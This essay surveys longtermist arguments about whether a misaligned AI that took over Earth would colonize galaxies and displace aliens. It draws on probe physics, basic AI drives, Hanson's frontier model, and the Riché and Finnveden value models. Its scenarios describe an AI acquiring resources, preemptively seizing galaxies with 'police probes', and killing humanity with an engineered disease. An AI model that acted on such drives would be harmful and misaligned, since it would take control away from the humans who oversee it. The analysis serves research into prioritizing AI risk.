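In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send probes from the solar system to every reachable galaxy. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can do. Their replicator is a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself. They gave it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI, because a small acorn weighs a gram and grows into an oak. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design.

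Magnetic guns or lasers in the solar system would bring the probes up to speed, but each probe has to carry the fuel to stop:

**Launch mass = payload × e^(artanh(v) ÷ u)**

Here v is the probe's speed and u is its rocket's exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light needs a launch mass about a million times its payload.

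| Rocket used for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column is based on a swarm of mirrors around the Sun that captures a third of its light. To build the swarm, machines would take Mercury apart, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the energy from each new batch of mirrors to mine more material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that this would take 31 years. Their galaxy counts are lower than those implied by Ord's figures because they count only bright galaxies and assume that the probes coast all the way.

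They consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. The fission rocket has to extract 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50 per cent, by the formula above, the launch mass would rise from 35 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes, but the launch would still need only about two days of the swarm's output.

Dust matters most at high speed. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade blast. If that is the most a probe could survive, 40 probes must be sent to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 7 × 10¹⁴ per galaxy and rule out the fastest probes. Slower probes need fewer than two per galaxy, which would rise to at most about a thousand with ten times the dust.

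These figures assume that each probe can pack itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre for the journey, but at that width 35 tonnes of uranium would form a needle 18 kilometres long. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, offers the more plausible solution that heavy probes can survive larger impacts. He finds that dust hardly matters for them compared with stopping. He also considers the thin gas between the stars, which strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons. At 86 per cent of the speed of light, it would deliver 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth.

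Travel at half the speed of light therefore looks feasible if the machines can be made to work. The machines are the larger uncertainty, since nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, or a device that still works after a billion years in space. But an AI would have a very long time to solve these problems, and there would be enough energy to launch much worse designs. Even with 500-tonne replicators, the swarm could power the launches in about 900 to 11,400 years.

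### Why an AI would go

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including a tendency to acquire resources and use them efficiently. This is because resources help with almost any goal. An AI with the goal of calculating digits of pi could turn matter into computers, and one with the goal of making paperclips could turn it into paperclips. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that matter and energy can be used for backups and protection.

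Even an AI that already has enough material has reason to spread out for protection. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, explains that a system can guard against destruction by making copies of itself and keeping them far apart, so that losing one matters less. But copies around a few nearby stars would protect it from most accidents, so protection alone would not lead an AI to expand to a billion galaxies.

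The possibility of rivals might give a non-conscious AI a reason to expand. In *Silence in the sky* (2013), a press release about the probe study, Armstrong calls preemption "perhaps the best reason for expansion". His example is a civilization that wants to stop one of its own factions from leaving, which it can do most surely by arriving everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg extend the reasoning to aliens. Even if every civilization were content to leave the universe alone, each would know that another could seize galaxies and use them against it. Since launching takes so few resources, each would be safer going first.

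An AI with this motive could take resources without using them. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that sit unobtrusively in each galaxy and prevent unauthorized changes. The probes would need almost none of the galaxy's resources, and the galaxy would look as natural as one settled by the quiet civilizations that Ivliev describes. But nobody else, including conscious life, could settle it.

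### Competition at the frontier

Even if few AIs set out to spread as fast as possible, competition could favour those that did. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so each star goes to whoever lands first. The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is:

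**G = R ÷ (C × A)**

- R is the resources the colony has available when it launches.
- C is the cost of each seed.
- A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive.

Suppose G is 10 at the frontier. A colony there could get ahead of its neighbours by launching sooner or sending its seeds farther, and still more than replace itself. Its descendants would then become the frontier, and others could overtake them in the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to 1 and each colony uses everything it has to found, on average, one more. Colonists who kept something back for other purposes would fall behind. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's essays, similarly argues that colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long end up outnumbered.

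Hanson's model is good evidence that the machines would expand, but not that they would keep control of the resources they reached. Colonists at the frontier use only resources they can exploit quickly. Capturing most of a star's light or extracting its mass could take too long, so they would move on without doing either. Colonists who fell behind would try to catch up with the frontier instead of settling. Conscious latecomers might then find most of a galaxy's energy still available, unless a second, slower wave of machines had come to use it. Hanson's model allows for such waves but does not work out what they would do.

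Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this kind of selection would happen. It needs many generations of colonies, because each generation can differ only a little from the last. But probes could reach every star in two or three generations by flying directly from the solar system to each galaxy and from there to its stars. An AI that expanded this way could keep its original goals and stay in control of its colonies. Sandberg also finds that even the fastest practical expansion uses only a tiny part of the resources it reaches, so competition would waste less than Hanson feared.

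Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier* that the result depends on how well the colonists coordinate. A single AI that copied itself faithfully would coordinate well, so whether it stayed to hold its galaxies would depend on its goals. Selection would matter more if thousands of rival AIs left Earth at about the same time.

None of these arguments requires consciousness. In Omohundro's argument, an AI needs only a goal and the ability to work out that more matter would help. Preemption requires a forecast of what rivals might do. Hanson's colonists are strategic, but selection also works on things that cannot plan, such as bacteria spreading across a dish. The arguments apply to conscious civilizations too. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could in principle store the data of about sixty million human brains, so if minds can run on computers, conscious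 settlers could travel with as little mass as the machines. The same reasons that make the machines likely to expand therefore also make it more likely that there are conscious beings for them to displace.

### Reasons it might stay at home

Omohundro's argument does not apply to every goal. An AI built to run one factory would gain almost nothing from a second galaxy, and Bostrom's resource-satiable goals are designed to limit the value of extra resources in the same way. But an AI with a limited goal might still expand. If its goal were to make the factory as likely as possible to keep running, another layer of defence would always help a little, and the most efficient way to deal with distant threats might be to occupy the places they could come from.

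Impatience would limit expansion more reliably. Suppose an AI values results one part in a million less for each year it has to wait, and that a galaxy would yield 10³⁰ times the resources used to send a probe there. After 69 million years, the discount would cancel that return. Expanding at half the speed of light, the AI would stop about 35 million light years from home, in a region that would contain around 200 galaxies at the average density. It would give just as little weight to distant threats. An AI this impatient would still expand, but R would be about 200 galaxies instead of hundreds of millions.

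An AI might also fail before it could leave Earth. For example, it could help kill everyone with an engineered disease while it still depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips. To launch probes, it would have to keep its own industry going for decades, and it might destroy that industry in the war that killed its makers. One participant in *Alien colonization of Earth's impact …* guessed that far fewer AIs could conquer space than could end human civilization. Evira replied that an agent able to take over the world single-handedly could probably settle some galaxies too. This is a good answer for a deliberate takeover by a capable AI, but not for a disaster that leaves neither humans nor machines in control.

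The participant who thought many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens had less orderly disasters like this in mind. Evira found it hard to think of any such catastrophe and asked for examples. The participant named Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which consider futures with many AI systems instead of a single dominant agent, and said it was hard to tell whether some of their scenarios would block aliens. The participant accepted that Omohundro's argument makes it likely that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources, but the two disagreed about whether the catastrophe would involve such an agent.

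A world of many AIs might be more likely to expand than a world with one. If a hundred independent AIs each had a 5 per cent chance of launching probes, the chance of at least one launch would be 99.4 per cent. This overstates the risk if the AIs are near-copies of one another, or if they watch each other closely enough to stop a launch. But Armstrong and Sandberg point out that as a civilization's energy supply grows, ever smaller groups would have enough energy to launch probes, so a ban would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely. Many AIs that never united would be worse at keeping others out, because some might trade with aliens or fight one another over territory.

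One participant in the discussion noted that we see no AI spreading through space, which is slight evidence that civilizations like ours do not usually produce such an AI. The evidence is weak because nobody would be here to observe an AI that had already taken our galaxy, and because we do not know how many civilizations have had the chance to build one.

### When the machines meet someone

Most estimates of the displaced share, including Finnveden's, assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. A reply in *Alien colonization of Earth's impact …* pointed out that this assumes defence is easier than attack.

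Sandberg gives a reason to expect that an AI could defend its territory. A civilization that can turn matter into energy could burn its resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would use up its own resources on the attack and gain nothing. Distance could also give the defender warning. Even at 99 per cent of the speed of light, an attack from a million light years away would arrive 10,000 years after the light from its launch, although that light might be too faint to notice. But the threat to burn everything would not deter an invader with another aim, such as eliminating a dangerous neighbour or rescuing conscious beings the machines were about to destroy.

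Tristan Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes a simple scenario in which defence fails. All the expanding civilizations within reach of one another fight, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the territory it holds. The winner gets everything it could have reached if it had been alone, and the others lose everything.

Suppose that machines from Earth hold 300 galaxies and a conscious rival holds 700. Without competition, the machines could have reached 600 of these 1,000 galaxies, and the rival could have reached 900.

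| Outcome | Machines hold | Rival holds | Rival's loss compared with having no machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 300 | 700 | 200 |
| War, machines win (30%) | 600 | 0 | 900 |
| War, rival wins (70%) | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| War, on average | 180 | 630 | 270 |

Both sides expect to do worse in a war than in peace, even before counting what the fighting destroys. On these numbers, war also raises the expected loss to conscious life from 200 galaxies to 270. But if the rival were much older and the machines had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the expected loss would fall to 90. War reduces the loss whenever the machines' chance of winning is below about 22 per cent, provided that the fighting destroys little. An advantage for attackers could therefore help or harm conscious life, depending on who is stronger. Cook concludes that people who hold the total view should, if they think war very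 likely, give more weight to universes in which we have no neighbours, because there is less to gain in the others.

Civilizations with different goals may also trade. Cook supposes that a civilization can spend resources on what a neighbour wants and get back x times as much of what it values. In this model, the share of neighbours' territory that offers a return better than x is e^(−kx), where k measures how scarce good trades are. If k is 1, 37 per cent of the territory offers some gain and 14 per cent at least doubles what the civilization puts in. If k is 0.1, the figures are 90 and 82 per cent. Nobody knows what k would be, so the model can show how much depends on trade but not how much trade to expect.

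### Leaving reserves or selling territory

The machines could spare some places for other civilizations while giving up very little. In the earlier example of three groups of civilizations, sparing the planets of the group that already existed when the machines arrived would lower the loss from 700 to 650 on the total view, and from 60 to 10 on a person-affecting view. Small reserves around inhabited planets would therefore prevent most of the harm if only existing people count, but very little of it if all the people who would have lived elsewhere count too.

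To reduce the loss on the total view, the machines would have to leave large areas open for others to settle. In the hundred-galaxy example, leaving a tenth of the galaxies that others would have reached lowers the loss from 57.6 to about 52. An AI that expanded out of fear of rivals would have reason to refuse even this, since a rival could emerge in the galaxies it left. It might instead let a civilization live on its own planet but stop it from building probes. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this possibility as an explanation for why we see no signs of other civilizations.

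Selling territory would suit an AI that cared only about resources. It might want metal, for instance, while its neighbours mainly wanted starlight. But the buyers have to pay, so only their net gain reduces the loss. Suppose the machines in the last table kept the peace and sold back 50 of the 200 galaxies that the rival had lost, for a price worth 20 galaxies to the rival. The loss would fall from 200 to 170. At a price worth 49, it would fall only to 199. The price would probably be lower if the rival could credibly threaten war or buy the same things elsewhere.

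If machines take a star before intelligent life appears around it, no civilization exists there to buy it from them. Trade can then at most let some other civilization use the star.

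## What the comparison implies for ranking catastrophes

If aliens would use the galaxies well, human survival is the best outcome, extinction that leaves the galaxies open is second, and a takeover by non-conscious machines is last. People often group the last two together. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate, held on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, about whether to prevent extinction or to improve the future if we survive. In it, Tremlett wanted to count a world with no humans and many non-conscious AIs as an extinction scenario. That makes sense if only life from Earth matters, but it ignores whether the galaxies stay open to aliens.

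### Three to one

One participant in *Alien colonization of Earth's impact …* used Finnveden's rounded figures to calculate the difference. The calculation assumes that aliens would eventually use 70 per cent of the territory that Earth's civilization could take, and would use it just as well as humans would. If human survival scores 1, extinction then scores 0.7 and the takeover scores 0. Preventing extinction therefore gains 0.3, while preventing the takeover gains 1, or about three times as much.

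The participant assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, that human and alien civilizations are equally valuable, and that the machines are worth the same as empty space. The ratio falls if aliens are less valuable. If they would do half as much good with each galaxy, extinction scores 0.35, and preventing the takeover is worth about one and a half times as much as preventing extinction. The ratio also depends on the assumption that the AI would certainly expand. If the chance of expansion is 50 per cent, as Riché estimates, a takeover leaves the galaxies open half the time and scores 0.35 on average, so preventing it gains 0.65, a little over twice as much as preventing extinction.

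The ratio compares equal reductions in probability, so it doesn't mean that takeover deserves three times the money. If a billion dollars could cut either the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points or the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, spending it to prevent extinction would do slightly more good.

The forum post *parfit singer aliens* makes a more extreme claim. It argues that if we discovered aliens nearby, there would probably be billions of civilizations in our galaxy. If we destroyed ourselves, another would take our place, so human expansion would mostly displace someone else's, and our future would hardly affect the total value in the universe. Preventing extinction would then gain almost nothing, but preventing a takeover would still gain the full value of whatever the machines would have taken. The argument works only if the neighbours expand. Billions of civilizations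 that never left their planets would not replace us, and if many of them did expand, we would probably have noticed.

### What survival is still worth

Finnveden's formula, p × R × (m − s × v), gives a more general answer. Preventing a pandemic or nuclear war raises p, the chance that Earth's civilization lasts long enough to expand. With the value it creates per galaxy (m) at 1 and the displaced share (s) at 0.64, the benefit depends on the value of aliens (v) as follows:

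| Value of aliens per galaxy, compared with humans | Value of preventing extinction, compared with a universe without aliens |
|---|---|
| Equal (v = 1) | 36% |
| Half as much (v = 0.5) | 68% |
| None (v = 0) | 100% |
| As much harm as humans do good (v = −1) | 164% |

Aligning AI or spreading good values raises m instead, and the value of doing so does not depend on what aliens would have done. People who expect aliens to do good therefore have some reason to move effort from preventing extinction to improving the future, while those who expect aliens to do harm have a reason to do the opposite.

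Like Tomasik, Finnveden considers when harmful human expansion would still be better than leaving room for aliens. Using the rounded figure of 70 per cent, he calculates that aliens would have to be more than 1.4 times as bad as humans. At 64 per cent, the threshold is about 1.6.

These adjustments are small compared with the numbers usually used in arguments about the far future. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said that aliens could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of about ten. Riché agreed, unless another civilization would soon arise on Earth or intelligent life is much more common than he thinks, for example because it can evolve around red dwarfs. A tenth of an astronomical value is still astronomical, so the adjustment matters mainly to people who have already decided to work on the long-term future and are choosing between projects.

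### Riché's model

Riché's 2025 model separates the chance that Earth's civilization expands from the chance that it turns out well:

**U = S × A + (1 − S) × C**

- U is the expected value of what happens in the territory Earth's civilization could take.
- S is the chance that this civilization expands, whether humans or machines run it.
- A is the chance that it is aligned, given that it expands. An aligned civilization is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0.
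- C is the expected value of what aliens would do if Earth's civilization did not expand.

In Riché's optimistic case, humanity has an even chance of aligning its AI and half of misaligned AIs expand, so S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and A is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67. Riché assumes that aliens would make up for about 75 per cent of what Earth's civilization would have achieved on average, based on multiplying 84 per cent for territory by 90 per cent for similarity. C is therefore 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5, and U is 0.625.

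When a civilization from Earth expands, it uses resources that would otherwise go to aliens. The outcome is worth 0.67 on average instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.17, so raising S, the chance of expansion, by one percentage point adds 0.0017 to U. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding leaves the resources to aliens, which raises the value of the outcome from 0 to 0.5. Aligning a civilization that would otherwise expand misaligned raises it from 0 to 1.

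| Share of Earth's expected value that aliens would make up | C | Raising the chance of expansion | Preventing misaligned expansion | Aligning a civilization that will expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 1 |

Riché gives the results for 0 and 75 per cent, and the other rows follow from the same formula. With no aliens, it makes no difference whether a misaligned AI expands. If aliens would account for more than half of the lost value, stopping such an AI from expanding does more good than preventing extinction.

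At 75 per cent, preventing misaligned expansion is worth three times as much as preventing extinction. The forum participant's ratio is similar only by coincidence, because the participant compared extinction with a takeover that humans avoid and survive. In Riché's model, the ratio for that comparison is six to one (1 against 0.17). Preventing extinction is worth less here because a third of the civilizations that then expand are misaligned.

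These figures assume that the same effort would shift any of the probabilities equally. Riché then adjusts them, assuming that a probability is easiest to change when it is close to 50 per cent, and gets 0.03, 0.12 and 0.22 for the three kinds of work. The last two figures look too high because the adjustment leaves out how often each kind of work would help. Making misaligned AIs less likely to expand helps only in the half of cases where alignment fails, and making expanding civilizations more likely to be aligned helps only in the three quarters of cases where a civilization expands. Including these factors gives 0.06 and 0.17, which keeps the order the same but halves the value of preventing misaligned expansion.

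The model also treats a civilization that never expands as extinct, although people could live happily on Earth for a very long time. A more important assumption is that aliens are about as good at alignment as we are. In Riché's pessimistic case, A is 0.02 and C is 0.015, so preventing misaligned expansion gains almost nothing. But if only humans were that bad at alignment and C stayed at 0.5, preventing misaligned expansion would gain 0.5, and raising the chance of expansion would lose 0.48.

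*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* concludes that people should worry less about whether Earth's civilization expands and more about whether it would be aligned if it did. The table supports this conclusion for anyone who accepts the inputs, because alignment scores highest in every row.

### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Riché's Plan B is to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread. One method would be to train every AI from the start towards the goals we would want it to have if alignment failed, which might include a strong preference for the near future or little interest in more resources. If alignment succeeded, the AI would let people replace those goals with better ones.

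A misaligned AI is by definition one whose training did not produce the intended goals, and training might fail to produce the backup goals too. Riché acknowledges that an AI might not fully learn or keep them. The plan could still work if simple limits are easier to teach than human values. For example, an AI might misunderstand what people want but still learn to care little about the distant future.

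MacAskill told Tremlett's symposium that hardly anyone is interested in making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better if it kills us all anyway, and he doesn't expect that to change much even if the problem comes to look pressing. He thinks this neglect is a reason to look into such questions, because the first researchers may find easy progress. Work on AI takeover also once seemed hopeless to him, and dozens of organizations now do it. These points support funding some early research, but they aren't evidence that Plan B would work.

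Riché also notes that controlling an early AI that could kill everyone but not settle space would prevent extinction, but might give people time to build a stronger one that does spread. On the model's assumptions, controlling the early AI could then do more harm than good, though Riché thinks this is unlikely. It could also give people time to solve alignment, which is worth more than anything else in the model.

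### Warning other civilizations

Another proposal is to warn aliens by radio. An AI that took over Earth might spread faster by signal than by probe if it sent a program that would take control of any civilization that ran it. The warning would tell aliens not to run or build anything from Earth's transmissions until they had confirmed that no hostile AI was sending them. Supporters suggest using existing equipment, such as the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, and aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, where many stars lie in the same direction.

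Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away. Probes travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would take a little over three million years to get there, so the warning would arrive some 600,000 years before them. A hostile signal sent a few decades after the warning would arrive only a few decades after it, but that might be enough time, since the aliens would only have to ignore the signal.

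Critics reply that the message would almost certainly fail. Sending a readable signal that far would take an enormous amount of energy, nobody knows where to aim it, and any older civilization watching Earth would already know what was happening here. Supporters answer that the main audience is the AI itself. If it thought aliens might have received the warning, it would expect to gain less from a takeover. The message could also ask aliens to treat the AI the way it had treated its makers, which might give it a reason to spare us.

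This effect is probably small. An AI that could reach billions of galaxies would lose little if aliens in one of them were forewarned, and it could estimate how likely it was that anyone had heard the warning. The promise of reciprocal treatment matters only if the AI expects to meet someone strong enough to reward or punish it. The warning might also make aliens distrust later messages from a friendly Earth, and those already nearby might decide to destroy us before we could build the AI. Even a successful warning would protect only civilizations that exist in time to receive it, not those that the machines prevent from ever arising, which account for much of the loss on the total view.

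### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody can check the most important inputs, because we have never observed another civilization, let alone what one would do with a galaxy. The displaced share also falls from 64 per cent to 3 per cent under the earlier even split between SIA and SSA. Preventing extinction would then keep 97 per cent of its value, and preventing a takeover would be worth 1.03 times as much as preventing extinction.

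The assumption that the machines feel nothing is just as uncertain. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance that an AI takeover would produce many conscious AIs at 80 per cent or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expected a single AI that was not conscious. If the chance is 80 per cent and aliens would otherwise recover 70 per cent of the value, conscious AIs would have to create at least 0.875 times as much value per galaxy as humans for a takeover to match an open universe on average (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7). They could easily create less, but the expected value of a takeover would no longer be zero.

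The figures also depend on a thousand galaxies being a thousand times as valuable as one. MacAskill doubts this. He imagines a large, happy and peaceful society that stays in our solar system until the Sun dies in about five billion years. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so on the usual total view this society might achieve less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. He finds that very hard to believe, though he admits that the alternatives have serious problems too. If the value of each civilization levels off once it has a few star systems, aliens who gained our galaxies would make up for little of the value lost with us, and machines that took those galaxies would do existing aliens little harm. Preventing extinction and preventing takeover would then be worth about the same, apart from the value of the civilizations that the machines stopped from arising.

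### Our future and theirs

At the symposium, the AI researcher Tyler John objected to Riché's assumption that humans and aliens would produce similar value. John said he can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. Riché replied that his claim is about how much value each kind of civilization would produce on average, not how much we can change it.

John's point about influence is a reason to save humanity in particular only if we expect to steer the future better than most civilizations would. Suppose that survival would let us double the value of our future while the value of aliens' futures stayed the same. In Finnveden's formula, m would rise to 2, and preventing extinction would gain 1.36 instead of 0.36. But other civilizations presumably also contain people trying to improve their future, and v already includes their successes. MacAskill suggested comparing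 our prospects with those of a civilization picked at random.

John expects Earth's civilization to achieve only about a millionth of the possible value by default. On that view, an extra 1 per cent chance of using 1 per cent of the universe in the best possible way would be a hundred times as valuable as preventing extinction for certain. If aliens would do no better by default, leaving galaxies for them would also achieve very little by comparison.

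John also asked whether letting a misaligned AI loose was much like letting aliens take over. Riché said it was not, because some alien civilizations would align their AI, so a random one has positive expected value, whereas with a misaligned AI we already know that alignment has failed.

### Extinction and the people now alive

The ranking is not an argument for causing extinction, which almost any moral view would condemn because it means killing everyone alive, whatever happened to distant galaxies afterwards. If extinction scores 0.7, survival scores less on average when the chance of takeover exceeds 30 per cent. But people can lower that chance by delaying dangerous AI or learning to align it, and survival without a takeover scores highest of all. The threshold is also too uncertain to justify anything irreversible, since it rises from 30 per cent to 97 per cent with a displaced share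 of 3 per cent.

A few billion deaths make little difference in these calculations, which include the populations of millions of galaxies, but on a person-affecting view they may be most of what matters. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who leans towards such a view, told the symposium that preventing extinction would save billions of people but that creating happy descendants would bring no further benefit. MacAskill pointed out that the non-identity problem stops us from benefiting particular descendants, whereas we can benefit particular aliens by leaving resources for them, because our actions today don't affect who those aliens are. This gives people with person-affecting views a reason to care about aliens born before any sign of the machines reaches them.

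Concern for people now alive is also enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent extinction. MacAskill noted that the US government values reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, it would be worth more than $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American by a tenth of a percentage point. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for much smaller decisions could be applied at this scale, but even a hundredth of $1 trillion is $10 billion. John thinks improving the future matters far more in theory, but said that in practice he spends more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he does not want to die in his thirties.
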